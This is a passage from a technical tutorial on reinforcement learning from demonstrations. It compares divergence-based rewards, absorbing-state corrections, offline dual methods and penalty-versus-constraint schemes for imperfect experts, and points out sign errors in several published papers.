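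Comparable bounds for ordinary policy-gradient methods contain only L(π) and a term in α. The demonstrations add a gain, δ/(1 − γ), and a loss, 8γβε_E/(1 − γ)². The gain is larger only if

β < (1 − γ)δ / (8γε_E).

If the margin δ is as large as ε_E, β must be below about 0.0013 at γ = 0.99, whereas the JS divergence can be as large as 0.69. The agent would have to match the expert almost exactly in every state before the demonstrations improved the bound.

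Even then, the theorem wouldn't guarantee an improvement in this case. If a single ε bounds all the advantages and δ = ε, the expert and the old policy must differ by a total variation of at least ½ in every state. A new policy with β below 0.0013 is within 0.05 of the expert in total variation, so it is at least 0.45 from the old policy. That makes α at least 0.4, so the α term subtracts about 8,000ε. The demonstrations add 100ε, and L(π) can exceed the old return by at most another 100ε.

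The assumption is also strong. If the driver took a pointless detour, the agent's action may already be better than the driver's in the states where the detour began, so the margin doesn't hold there. Kang and colleagues therefore claim the margin only for early training. As explained earlier, lowering the occupancy divergence need not make β small, so support for the algorithm must come from experiments.

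### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

The objective leads to the reward −log(1 − D), but other methods use different functions of the same discriminator. Every function in the table increases with D, so pairs that look more like the expert's get a higher reward.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | very negative | very negative |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
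| 0.679 (staying in A) | 1.135 | −0.388 | 0.747 |
| near 1 | very large | near 0 | very large |

The functions differ most in how strongly they guide an agent that is still far from the expert. If D is 0.001 for one action and 0.002 for another, −log(1 − D) differs by only 0.001 between them, while log D differs by 0.69. The functions also differ in sign, which matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts.

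Many programs stop adding up rewards when an episode ends, which is the same as giving zero reward from then on. If the demonstration reward is always positive, every additional step before the end then increases the total. At D = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, surviving for 100 more steps adds 0.693 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 44, before multiplying by c. With log D, the same 100 steps subtract about 44, so the agent gets a higher total by ending the episode early. This happens even when the agent matches the expert perfectly, since D is then 0.5 everywhere.

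The docking robot might therefore wait outside its dock. Docking at step 200 instead of step 100 reduces the task return by 0.23. If D is about 0.5 during the additional steps, they add 16.1c of reward, discounted to the start of the run, so waiting increases the total return whenever c exceeds 0.014. This corresponds to a normalised penalty weight λ above 2.9. In Kang and colleagues' convention, where c = λ, a weight of 0.02 would be enough.

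Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with no task reward. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, then to state 2 again and the goal. A discriminator trained on these two routes gives D = ½ for the move from state 1 to state 2, ⅔ for the move into the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (They print 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms.) At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the route with the loop earns 2.44, even though the discriminator classifies the step back correctly.

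They also found the opposite effect, where the sign of the reward helped an agent that had learned nothing from the expert. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep moving without falling. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrations. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations helped.

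A designer can check for this with a control run that replaces the demonstration reward with a constant of the same sign and leaves everything else unchanged. The constant could be 0.693c per step for −log(1 − D) and −0.693c for log D. If the control agent does as well as the penalised one, the benefit came from changing the length of episodes. For log D, the control tests whether time pressure alone explains the result.

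The bias comes from leaving out what happens after an episode ends. The occupancy measure in the objective counts that time as spent in an *absorbing state*, such as the "docked" state where the robot stays. If the absorbing state also receives a demonstration reward, every run has the same total discounted duration, and adding a constant to the reward no longer favours any policy. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore add the absorbing state to both the expert's recordings and the agent's rollouts, but only for runs that reached a true terminal state. They mark it with an extra input to the discriminator and learn its reward like any other. In practice, learning the absorbing state's total future reward through the ordinary training updates was much more stable than computing it with a formula.

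In the three-state example, with discounted occupancy measures that include the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) ranks the routes correctly. The expert's route earns 70.0 and the route with the loop earns 69.0. Most of each total comes from time spent in the absorbing state, which the expert's route reaches two steps sooner.

They also tested the remedy on two simulated robot-arm tasks in which finishing quickly matters: reaching a block, and pushing one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. Their full method learned quickly. But their printed algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), so the improvement may come from the change of reward function as well as from the treatment of the absorbing state.

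That third reward is the logarithm of the density ratio and can take either sign, but it still needs the absorbing state. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early.

Including the absorbing state removes the accidental preference about time but not the one built into the divergence. If the driver docked at step 200 and the agent docks at step 100, the "docked" state has a weight of 0.134 in the expert's occupancy measure and 0.366 in the agent's. The optimal D in that state is 0.27, so the reward is 0.31 per step, compared with 0.69 at a perfect match. The agent is still penalized for docking earlier than the driver did, and the task reward has to make up for that penalty.

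### A misprinted loss and conflicting labels

Chen and Xu follow POfD's derivation but print 1 − log D where the standard loss has log(1 − D). Their discriminator would then maximise

E_E[log D] + E_π[1 − log D].

Taken literally, this score has no maximum unless the occupancy measures already match. Wherever the agent visits a pair more often than the expert does, lowering D towards zero raises the score without limit. In the two-state world, the agent has a weight of 0.526 on pairs the expert never visits. Setting D to one in a million on those pairs adds 7.8 to the score, which Chen and Xu present as a lower bound on a JS divergence. Where the expert visits a pair more often, the best D is exactly 1. The discriminator would therefore show only whether the agent or the expert visits a pair more often, not the density ratio.

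They describe the loss as the usual one for generative adversarial networks and label expert pairs as true and agent pairs as false, so their program probably used the standard version. But the misprint affects their derivation of the reward. It leads them to r + λ(log D − 1), and they drop the constant −1 to get a demonstration reward of log D. The standard loss leads to −log(1 − D), which has the opposite sign. Dropping the constant can also change what the agent learns. If rewards stop at the end of an episode, −λ per step penalizes longer episodes, which matters in their grid worlds because the agent's task is to reach a goal quickly.

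Papers also differ in what the discriminator's output means. For Ho and Ermon, D near 1 means "agent", so their cost log D corresponds to log(1 − D) here. Their λ is the weight on an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and not the penalty weight. They used the bonus on only one task. Kostrikov and colleagues print the discriminator's objective with Ho and Ermon's labeling, but their reward formulas and three-state example assume the opposite labeling. A programmer who copied both the objective and the rewards would reward the agent for behaving unlike the expert.

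## Choosing a divergence and a way to estimate it

The discriminator recovers the density ratio u = ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a), which we can use to build many penalties besides the JS divergence. The choice of penalty matters most when the agent cannot match the expert exactly, because each penalty then favours a different compromise. The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy use distances or similarities between state-action pairs instead of density ratios, so they can guide an agent even if it never visits the expert's state-action pairs.

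### The reward that each f-divergence gives

An *f-divergence* averages a function of the density ratio over the agent's visits:

D_f = Σ ρ_π(s,a) f(u(s,a)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), or *forward KL*. Setting f(u) = −log u gives KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), or *reverse KL*.

If the agent visits one pair slightly more often, that pair gets more weight in the sum and its ratio u falls. The combined effect on D_f is f(u) − u f′(u). The demonstration reward is the negative of this:

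r_f(u) = u f′(u) − f(u).

For the JS divergence, this gives ½ log(1 + u) plus a constant. The first term is half the −log(1 − D) derived earlier. The table omits additive constants, but they matter when episodes vary in length.

| Divergence | f(u) | Reward | u = 0.01 | u = 1 | u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | u | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| JS | ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)] | ½ log(1 + u) | 0.005 | 0.35 | 2.31 |
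| Reverse KL | −log u | log u | −4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Chi-squared (agent‖expert) | 1/u − 1 | −2/u | −200 | −2 | −0.02 |
| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ above u = 1, −½ below | −0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the agent for neglecting pairs that the expert visits, but hardly distinguishes between pairs that the expert rarely visits. Chi-squared penalises neglect only lightly and separates rarely visited pairs sharply, so it suits a penalty meant to keep an agent away from behaviour that is rare in the demonstrations. Total variation reflects only whether the agent visits a pair too often or too seldom.

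All of these rewards rise with u, as does the reward r_f from any f-divergence, because the slope of r_f is u f″(u) and a convex f has f″ ≥ 0. Conversely, any smooth reward function r that rises with u comes from the f-divergence with f(u) = u ∫₁ᵘ r(t)/t² dt. A designer can therefore test whether small policy steps on a new reward will reduce some f-divergence by checking that the reward never falls as u grows.

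FAIRL, a published method for forward KL, fails this check. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists its reward as −u log u. This is −f(u), the reward one gets by differentiating the sum while holding u fixed. It rises until u = 0.37 and then falls. At the sofa, where the driver goes left 90 per cent of the time and the agent goes left or right with equal probability, u is 1.8 for left and 0.2 for right. FAIRL's rewards are −1.06 for left and 0.32 for right, so a small policy step makes the agent turn right more often, which increases the forward KL. The full derivative gives rewards of 1.8 and 0.2, which move the agent closer to the driver's behaviour. FAIRL's inventors argue that its reward makes the agent cover the expert's distribution gradually, from the outside in, but FAIRL did poorly in both comparisons described below.

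There are two ways to estimate these rewards from samples. The simpler is to train the usual classifier, read off u = D/(1 − D), and apply whichever reward function the designer has chosen. Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, instead train a network φ(s,a) for the chosen divergence. They use the *convex conjugate* f*(t), which is the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u. For any φ,

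D_f ≥ E_E[φ(s,a)] − E_π[f*(φ(s,a))],

with equality when φ = f′(u). Both averages come from samples, and f*(φ) serves as the reward. Either way the estimated ratio is least reliable where one of the distributions has almost no samples, and the rewards for forward KL and chi-squared magnify errors there.

### An expert with two habits

Suppose a post stands in the middle of a corridor, and the driver passes it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If the agent's policy can give left and right separate probabilities, it can match the driver exactly, which makes every f-divergence zero. But many robot policies draw the steering angle from a single bell curve of fixed width, and if that curve is centered on the average of the left and right turns, its center points straight at the post.

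The choice of divergence affects which behaviour is best for such an agent. For example, it can determine whether always going left scores better than going left 40 per cent of the time, going right 40 per cent, and hitting the post 20 per cent.

| | Always left | Sometimes hits the post |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Chi-squared (agent‖expert) | 1.00 | infinite |
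| JS | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Forward KL requires the agent to cover both habits, whatever else it does. Reverse KL and chi-squared allow it to settle on one habit but forbid anything the driver never does. JS, often described as a compromise, is lower here for the agent that crashes, and would remain lower until that agent hit the post in half of its runs.

Ke and colleagues tested this on two toy problems. The first is a single choice among three actions, of which the expert uses two. The second is a 3 × 3 grid whose centre the expert avoids by going left or right. They listed every policy in a restricted set and computed the exact divergences. The best policy under reverse KL used only one of the expert's two behaviours, while the best policies under forward KL and JS mixed both and sometimes chose the bad option. When they varied the noise in the mixed policy,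 the single-behaviour policy nearly always scored better under reverse KL, the mixture scored better under forward KL, and the results for JS fell in between.

The advantage was smaller when the policy was trained by gradient steps. In the three-action problem, reverse KL gave the expert's two actions probabilities of 0.77 and 0.06 and the bad action 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the bad action under JS. Reverse KL concentrated the policy on one of the expert's actions but did not make the agent much safer. Changing the policy class to one that can represent two separate peaks addresses the cause more directly.

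Ke and colleagues considered pure imitation. Adding a task reward gives another reason to consider reverse KL, because it lets the agent commit to whichever of the expert's habits earns more reward. At a single decision, the reverse KL penalty for always following a habit that the expert shows with probability p is −log p, which is 0.69 for p = ½ and 2.30 for p = 0.1. The forward KL penalty is infinite, so the agent must sometimes go right, however much shorter the left-hand route is.

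Behavioural cloning has the same tendency as forward KL because it minimises the forward KL divergence between the distributions of whole runs. Ke and colleagues show that this follows from maximising the probability of the recorded actions, since the environment's transition probabilities cancel out.

### When the agent never meets the expert

Early in training, the agent may visit no state that appears in the demonstrations. The optimal discriminator then outputs 1 on every expert pair and 0 on every agent pair. The JS divergence is log 2, its maximum, and the reward −log(1 − D) is zero wherever the agent goes, so it doesn't favor any action. Reverse KL is infinite. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the signal fails when the agent most needs it. An imperfectly trained or deliberately smoothed discriminator still varies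 between the agent's states, which helps explain why the method often works anyway, but the JS divergence doesn't determine the direction of that variation.

The *Wasserstein distance* adds the missing information, a distance d(x,y) between state-action pairs. If one thinks of the agent's occupancy measure as a pile of sand and the expert's as another, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other:

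W₁(ρ_π, ρ_E) = min_Γ Σ Γ(x,y) d(x,y).

Γ(x,y) is the amount of weight moved from x to y, and its totals must equal ρ_π on one side and ρ_E on the other. An equivalent formula, more convenient for training, is

W₁(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max_g { E_E[g] − E_π[g] },

where the *critic* g may not change by more than d(x,y) between any two pairs x and y. This limit forces g to slope gradually from the expert's states to the agent's, and g itself is the reward.

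*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a *kernel* k(x,y), a measure of similarity such as exp(−d(x,y)²/2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With x and x′ drawn from the expert and y and y′ from the agent,

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2 E[k(x,y)].

The corresponding reward for a pair z is 2(E_E[k(z,x)] − E_π[k(z,y)]), which is twice the difference between z's average similarity to the expert's pairs and its average similarity to the agent's. The designer can compute this from samples without training a network. Kim and Park based an imitation method on kernel embeddings in 2018, and a method in the next section uses MMD as a soft constraint.

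In the simplest case, the expert is always at one point in a corridor and the agent is always at another.

| | Agent 7 m away | Agent 2 m away |
|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| W₁ | 7 | 2 |
| MMD², σ = 1 m | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| MMD², σ = 5 m | 1.25 | 0.15 |

JS stays constant as the agent approaches, while W₁ falls by 1 for every metre. How much MMD falls depends on the kernel's bandwidth. With σ = 1 m, moving from 7 m to 6 m lowers it by only about 0.00000003, which would be undetectable in the noise. A wider kernel makes the change detectable, but it also makes small differences harder to detect once the agent is close. The designer can start with a wide kernel and narrow it, or sum kernels of several widths.

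Both measures work well only if the underlying distance suits the task. If the driver's path lies behind a wall, straight-line distance rewards the robot for pressing against the wall. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues suggest using the length of the shortest route for navigation, or distance in a learned representation for high-dimensional observations. The designer also has to decide how many metres of position error equal one radian of heading error. This choice isn't needed with f-divergences, which ignore geometry.

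Computing an exact transport plan between two sets of N points takes time of order N³ log N. A common approximation adds a smoothing term to the plan and takes time of order N² per iteration. But the smoothed cost is generally not zero even when the two distributions are identical, so the agent is still penalized after a perfect match unless the designer subtracts the extra cost. Training a critic avoids computing the transport plan, but it brings back the alternating updates of adversarial training and requires enforcing the limit on g.

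### Fitting the expert's density

Another way to avoid adversarial training is to model ρ_E directly. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = E_π[log ρ_E(s,a)] + H(ρ_π),

where H is the *entropy* of the agent's occupancy measure, which is larger when its visits are more spread out. A designer can fit a density model q to the demonstrations once and use log q as a reward that never changes. The entropy term is essential, because without it the agent would seek out the single most probable pair and stay there.

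Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*. Since ρ_π can't be evaluated directly, they replace its entropy with a lower bound that rewards random actions and a strong statistical link between consecutive states. For continuous states, the bound assumes a deterministic environment in which different actions always lead to different next states.

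They gave each method one complete recording and tested it on five simulated walking and running tasks, with five repetitions each. On the humanoid, the expert scored 5,417 and their method 5,305, while behavioural cloning scored 353 and Ho and Ermon's adversarial method 204. The methods also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

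The density model can fail in ways that are hard to notice beforehand. With an alternative density model, the same method scored 6,088 on the humanoid but only 555 on Ant, a four-legged robot whose expert scored 4,362. That model had assigned high density to regions the expert did not favour, and the agent found them. A fixed reward cannot correct such mistakes, but a discriminator can correct them as the agent exploits them, because it trains on the agent's new behaviour.

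The weight on the second part of the entropy bound also mattered. With a weight of zero, the simulated cheetah scored 5,658, well above its expert's 4,142, but its actions were less like the expert's than with the chosen weight of 0.005. With a weight of 0.1, it scored 103.

### Learning from recordings alone

The methods so far need the agent to run in the environment. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the designer has only the demonstrations and perhaps a larger set of recordings of mixed quality. DemoDICE, a 2022 method, works in this setting. Write ρ_U for the state-action distribution of all the recordings pooled together. As Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, present it, the objective is

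maximise −KL(ρ‖ρ_E) − α KL(ρ‖ρ_U).

The α term keeps the agent close to behaviour that the data covers. Both averages are over ρ, the agent's occupancy measure, which the designer cannot sample. The derivation removes ρ in four steps.

**Changing the reference distribution.** Define R(s,a) = log(ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_U(s,a)). Because KL(ρ‖ρ_E) = KL(ρ‖ρ_U) − E_ρ[R], the objective becomes

E_ρ[R] − (1 + α) KL(ρ‖ρ_U).

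R acts as a reward. A classifier trained once on the demonstrations and the pooled recordings estimates R, which stays fixed because neither dataset changes.

**Adding the flow constraints.** The variable is now ρ rather than a policy, so ρ has to satisfy the flow constraint in each state. Give each constraint a multiplier ν(s), which acts as a price on violating it. Collecting the terms that contain ρ(s,a) gives

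(1 − γ) E_{p₀}[ν(s)] + E_ρ[A_ν(s,a)] − (1 + α) KL(ρ‖ρ_U),

with A_ν(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s), where s′ is the next state. This has the form of an advantage, with ν as the value function.

**Solving for ρ.** For a fixed ν, setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives the *importance weight* of each pair:

w(s,a) = ρ(s,a)/ρ_U(s,a) = exp(A_ν(s,a)/(1 + α)) / Z,

where Z = E_U[exp(A_ν/(1 + α))] makes ρ sum to 1. Substituting this back leaves a problem in ν alone:

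minimise (1 − γ) E_{p₀}[ν(s)] + (1 + α) log E_U[exp(A_ν(s,a)/(1 + α))].

Every average is now over starting states or recorded pairs. The problem is convex in ν, so the optimal ν gives the optimal ρ.

**Recovering a policy.** The designer trains a policy by behavioural cloning on all the recordings, weighting each state-action pair by w to maximise E_U[w(s,a) log π(a|s)]. Chu and colleagues print "minimizes", which would train the policy to avoid the best actions. They also omit Z from the weights, but this doesn't affect cloning because scaling all the weights by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged.

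The same derivation can include a task reward r if the recordings contain one. For the objective J(π) − λ KL(ρ‖ρ_E) − α KL(ρ‖ρ_U), the derivation uses λR + r/(1 − γ) in place of R and λ + α in place of 1 + α, and is otherwise unchanged.

The weights can only raise or lower the importance of recorded pairs, so the recordings must cover whatever the expert does, with ρ_U positive wherever ρ_E is. They must also contain enough connected behaviour to support a valid occupancy measure. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* computes R from states alone and requires only that the recordings cover the expert's *states*, which is much weaker than covering every possible state and action. If the designer has only the expert's demonstrations, then ρ_U = ρ_E and R is zero everywhere. If the recorded frequencies also satisfy the flow constraints,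 every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary behavioural cloning, so it would not help the docking robot, which has only a single log.

The α term also introduces a bias. Suppose the sofa is a one-step problem, the driver goes left 90 per cent of the time, and the pooled recordings are split evenly between left and right. With α = 0 the learned policy also goes left 90 per cent of the time, but with α = 1 it goes left only 75 per cent of the time. *OLLIE* (2024) criticises DemoDICE for this bias and for needing a carefully chosen α. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) finds the constraint too conservative when most of the additional data is poor, and relaxes it.

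*Versatile Offline Imitation* extends the derivation to other f-divergences, partly because the exponential in the KL version can be numerically unstable. With chi-squared, the weights grow linearly in the advantage instead of exponentially.

### What large comparisons found

The divergence determines the reward in theory, but other training choices can matter as much in practice. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, randomly varying more than 50 choices. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly the best score a designer could expect after trying 13 random configurations.

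The best reward function depended on the source of the demonstrations. The reverse-KL reward, log D − log(1 − D), did best with demonstrations from trained agents, while −log(1 − D) did best with human demonstrations. Most earlier work had tested imitation methods on artificial demonstrations, which Orsini and colleagues conclude are a poor substitute for human ones. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, so the results suggest that the ranking can change but are weaker evidence that −log(1 − D) is generally best for human data.

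They also found that, without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives in tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. Rescaling the observations to a standard range often changed performance more than the choice of reward did, sometimes for the worse. The discriminator sometimes needed a learning rate over a hundred times lower than the agent's. Special regularisers, which keep the discriminator from becoming too sharp, mattered only on harder tasks, and standard methods such as dropout often did as well as those designed for adversarial training.

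These experiments tested pure imitation, so adding a task reward could change the ranking, for instance by providing the guidance that a weak demonstration reward lacks.

In October 2025, Chirra and colleagues searched for a better reward function automatically. They started from four existing functions of log u and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. For each candidate, they trained an agent on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The best candidates became the parents of the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

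r = ½ sigmoid(log u) × (tanh(log u) + 1),

which simplifies to u³/(1 + u + u² + u³). It stays between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for pairs the expert rarely visits. At log u = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random behaviour, it pays 0.002, whereas −log(1 − D) pays 0.127. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20 per cent and raised the score by 12.5 per cent compared with −log(1 − D), the best existing function.

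They then tested the new function on two other simple games and five simulated movement tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 repetitions. It clearly beat the existing functions on the games. On the movement tasks, it had the highest mean but a slightly lower median than the reverse-KL reward. The gain also depended on how they regularised the discriminator, and the new function won in three of five settings. On the three games, it scored 0.85 against 0.73 for −log(1 − D) with the regulariser used in the search, 0.80 against 0.32 with another, and 0.80 against 0.85 with none.

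The games' episodes varied in length, so some of the differences may reflect the bias towards longer or shorter episodes. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor scores of two existing functions on the games to negative rewards that encourage ending episodes early.

They also state that the new function has no theoretical guarantee because it does not correspond to a valid f-divergence. That is true if one sets f = −r. But the function rises with u, so by the rule above it is the reward for another f-divergence, and small steps with an exact density ratio reduce that divergence. The rule does not guarantee that adversarial training with an estimated ratio will converge, but the older functions have no such guarantee either.

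### Matching the method to the situation

These are starting points. Much of the evidence is small-scale, so it is worth comparing at least two options on the actual task.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run in the environment and its states overlap with the expert's | Discriminator with the JS or reverse-KL reward | Absorbing state, observation scaling, discriminator learning rate |
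| Human demonstrations | Discriminator with −log(1 − D) | Whether a constant reward does as well |
| Several expert habits, any of which will do | Reverse KL | Whether the policy still mixes habits |
| Several expert habits, all of which must survive | Forward KL, with a policy that can represent them separately | Very large rewards where the agent rarely goes |
| The agent must avoid anything rare in the demonstrations | Chi-squared (agent‖expert) | Errors in very small density ratios |
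| Agent and expert do not overlap | Wasserstein distance, or MMD with a wide kernel | Whether the distance respects walls and units |
| Adversarial training is unstable and demonstrations are very few | Fitted density with an entropy bonus | High density in places the expert never went |
| No further runs in the environment, but many mixed recordings | Dual method (DemoDICE and its successors) | Coverage of the expert's behaviour, and the size of α |
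| No further runs and only the demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Errors that compound after a small drift |

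## Setting the penalty weight when the expert is imperfect

If the expert is very good at the task, setting the penalty weight λ too high does little harm, because the penalty pulls the agent towards behaviour that earns a high return. If the expert is mediocre, the same weight can keep the agent's return close to the expert's.

### A single choice between two actions

Suppose the agent makes one decision. One action earns a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, and the expert takes the better action only 20 per cent of the time. With a reverse-KL penalty, the agent maximises

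Σ π(a) r(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_E(a)).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must not change the total. That requires r(a) − λ log(π(a)/π_E(a)) to be the same for every action, so

π(a) ∝ π_E(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

The expert takes the better action with odds of 1 to 4, and the task reward multiplies those odds by exp(1/λ). That factor is 1.1 at λ = 10, 2.7 at λ = 1, and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1, so the agent takes the better action with probability 0.22, 0.40, and 0.9998, respectively.

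If the designer's estimate of π_E gives the better action a probability of zero, multiplying that probability by any factor still gives zero, so no positive λ permits the action. With a single recorded drive, this is normally the case for every turn the driver didn't take. Replacing the zero with a small number permits the action, but λ must still be low for the agent to choose it often. With an estimate of 0.001, λ has to fall to 0.145 before the agent takes the better action half the time, compared with 0.72 if the estimate is 0.2.

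A Jensen-Shannon (JS) penalty behaves differently because it never exceeds λ log 2. The table gives the probability of the better action under the best policy.

| λ | Reverse KL, expert 0.2 | Reverse KL, expert 0 | JS, expert 0.2 | JS, expert 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under a JS penalty, any policy whose return beats the expert's by more than λ log 2 scores higher than copying the expert, however unusual its single choices or whole runs are. (In the convention of Kang and colleagues, which drops the normalisation and the factor ½, this threshold is about 139λ at γ = 0.99.) A finite threshold is useful if the expert is merely clumsy, but it means that a JS penalty can't strictly forbid anything. The table also shows that a given λ is much stricter under reverse KL than under JS.

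### How a fixed penalty moves the best policy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) analyse what happens when the expert is suboptimal. They call an expert imperfect if small changes to its policy could raise its return, or if its policy is a local optimum with a lower return than a perfect expert's.

The paper's first two propositions compare gradients at the policy with the highest return. The gradient of the return J is zero there, so the gradient of the penalised objective J − λD is −λ∇D. If the expert follows that policy, the divergence D is at its minimum, so ∇D is also zero and the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Otherwise, ∇D is generally not zero, so the policy with the highest return is no longer an optimum of the penalised objective, and training that converges will converge to a policy with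 a lower return.

Jing and colleagues state the stronger form of this result only "under certain conditions". The conditions matter because, with a total-variation penalty in the one-step example, any λ below 1 leaves the best policy unchanged. Raising the probability of the better action by 0.01 increases the reward by 0.01 and the penalty by only 0.01λ. The propositions also don't give the size of the loss, which can be small. With reverse KL at λ = 0.1, the agent gives up only 0.0002 of the available reward.

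The same concern arises when a designer first trains a policy by imitation and then improves it with reinforcement learning. Gong, Feng and colleagues found in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations* that imperfect demonstrations can bias the later learning, and that the KL penalty commonly used to stabilise this learning limits improvement further.

### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

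Jing and colleagues propose to limit the divergence instead of charging for it:

maximise J(π) subject to D(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ d.

Their third proposition is that some finite tolerance d is large enough for the best policy to satisfy the constraint. The constrained problem then has the same solution as the original task. In the one-step example, always taking the better action has a reverse KL of log 5, or about 1.61, from the expert, so the best policy satisfies the constraint for any tolerance of at least 1.61.

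With a tolerance of 0.5, the best permitted policy takes the better action with probability 0.66. A fixed penalty with λ = 0.49 gives the same policy. In this example, a tight constraint is equivalent to a penalty whose weight the optimiser computes, and a loose one is equivalent to a penalty with zero weight. The constraint has two advantages, though. If the designer multiplies all the task rewards by ten, λ has to change but the tolerance doesn't. And once the agent is well inside the permitted region, only the task reward affects it.

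The proposition doesn't help the designer find d, because that requires knowing how far the best policy is from the expert's. For JS, a tolerance of log 2 is always enough, but it permits every policy and so provides no guidance. For reverse KL, the proposition fails if the best policy does something the expert never does, since the divergence is then infinite.

Jing and colleagues therefore start with a small tolerance and enlarge it after every update:

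d_{k+1} = d_k (1 + ε).

With ε = 0.001, the tolerance grows to 2.7 times its initial value after 1,000 updates and 148 times after 5,000. In an earlier workshop paper, *Mimicry Constraint Policy Optimization*, Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain that the tolerance should grow because a small one guides exploration at the beginning but later holds the agent to the demonstrations' mistakes.

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

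1. Run the current policy and estimate three things from the samples: the gradient g of the return, the gradient b of the divergence, and a matrix H that describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its parameters.
2. Check whether any step within a fixed KL distance δ of the current policy can bring the divergence below d_k, using a linear approximation of the divergence.
3. If so, take the step that most improves the approximate return while respecting both limits. Shorten it if the real divergence turns out to be too large.
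4. If not, ignore the task reward for this update and only reduce the divergence.
5. Enlarge the tolerance.

The step in the third stage has the form

Δθ = (1/μ) H⁻¹ (g − νb),

where μ and ν are the multipliers for the KL limit and the divergence limit. The multiplier ν plays the role of the penalty weight. The optimiser recomputes it at every update, and it is zero whenever the divergence limit has no effect. Jing and colleagues print the step with the opposite overall sign and a plus before νb. That is correct if g is the gradient of a loss, but their stated problem maximises the return, so a programmer who copied both would make the policy worse.

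Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the divergence without a discriminator. The limit δ on each step also helps when there are few demonstrations, because the estimate of b is then noisy and a long step could go too far in the wrong direction.

A decaying penalty weight is simpler. The penalty's effect on the best policy shrinks with λ, so a weight that falls to zero eventually leaves only the task reward. But the weight decays on a fixed schedule. If it starts at 1 and halves every 100 updates, it is below 0.01 after 700 updates, whether or not the docking robot has found its dock. The growing tolerance also follows a schedule, but the algorithm still responds to the agent's behaviour, pulling the agent back as long as it is outside the permitted region.

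Neither schedule suits a penalty meant to preserve a style or restrain an agent, since both withdraw the demonstrations' influence late in training.

### POfD's results with poor demonstrations

Kang and colleagues report results for POfD that look much better than the propositions might suggest. The agent had a single poor demonstration for each task except Reacher, for which it had 15. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a randomly placed ball. They ran each experiment five times with different random initialisations.

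The simulators normally give a dense reward at every step. Kang and colleagues replaced it with a sparse reward during training but scored the final policies on the dense reward, averaged over 500 runs. The exception was Reacher, which they scored on the sparse reward. In the table, "dense-reward training" means ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward and no demonstrations.

| Task | What earns a reward of 1 | Demonstration | Dense-reward training | POfD |
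|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaching the end state | −165 | −98.75 | −98.35 ± 9.35 |
| Cart Pole | Surviving for a set time | 49 | 500 | 500 ± 0 |
| Hopper | Each unit of forward movement | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 ± 264 |
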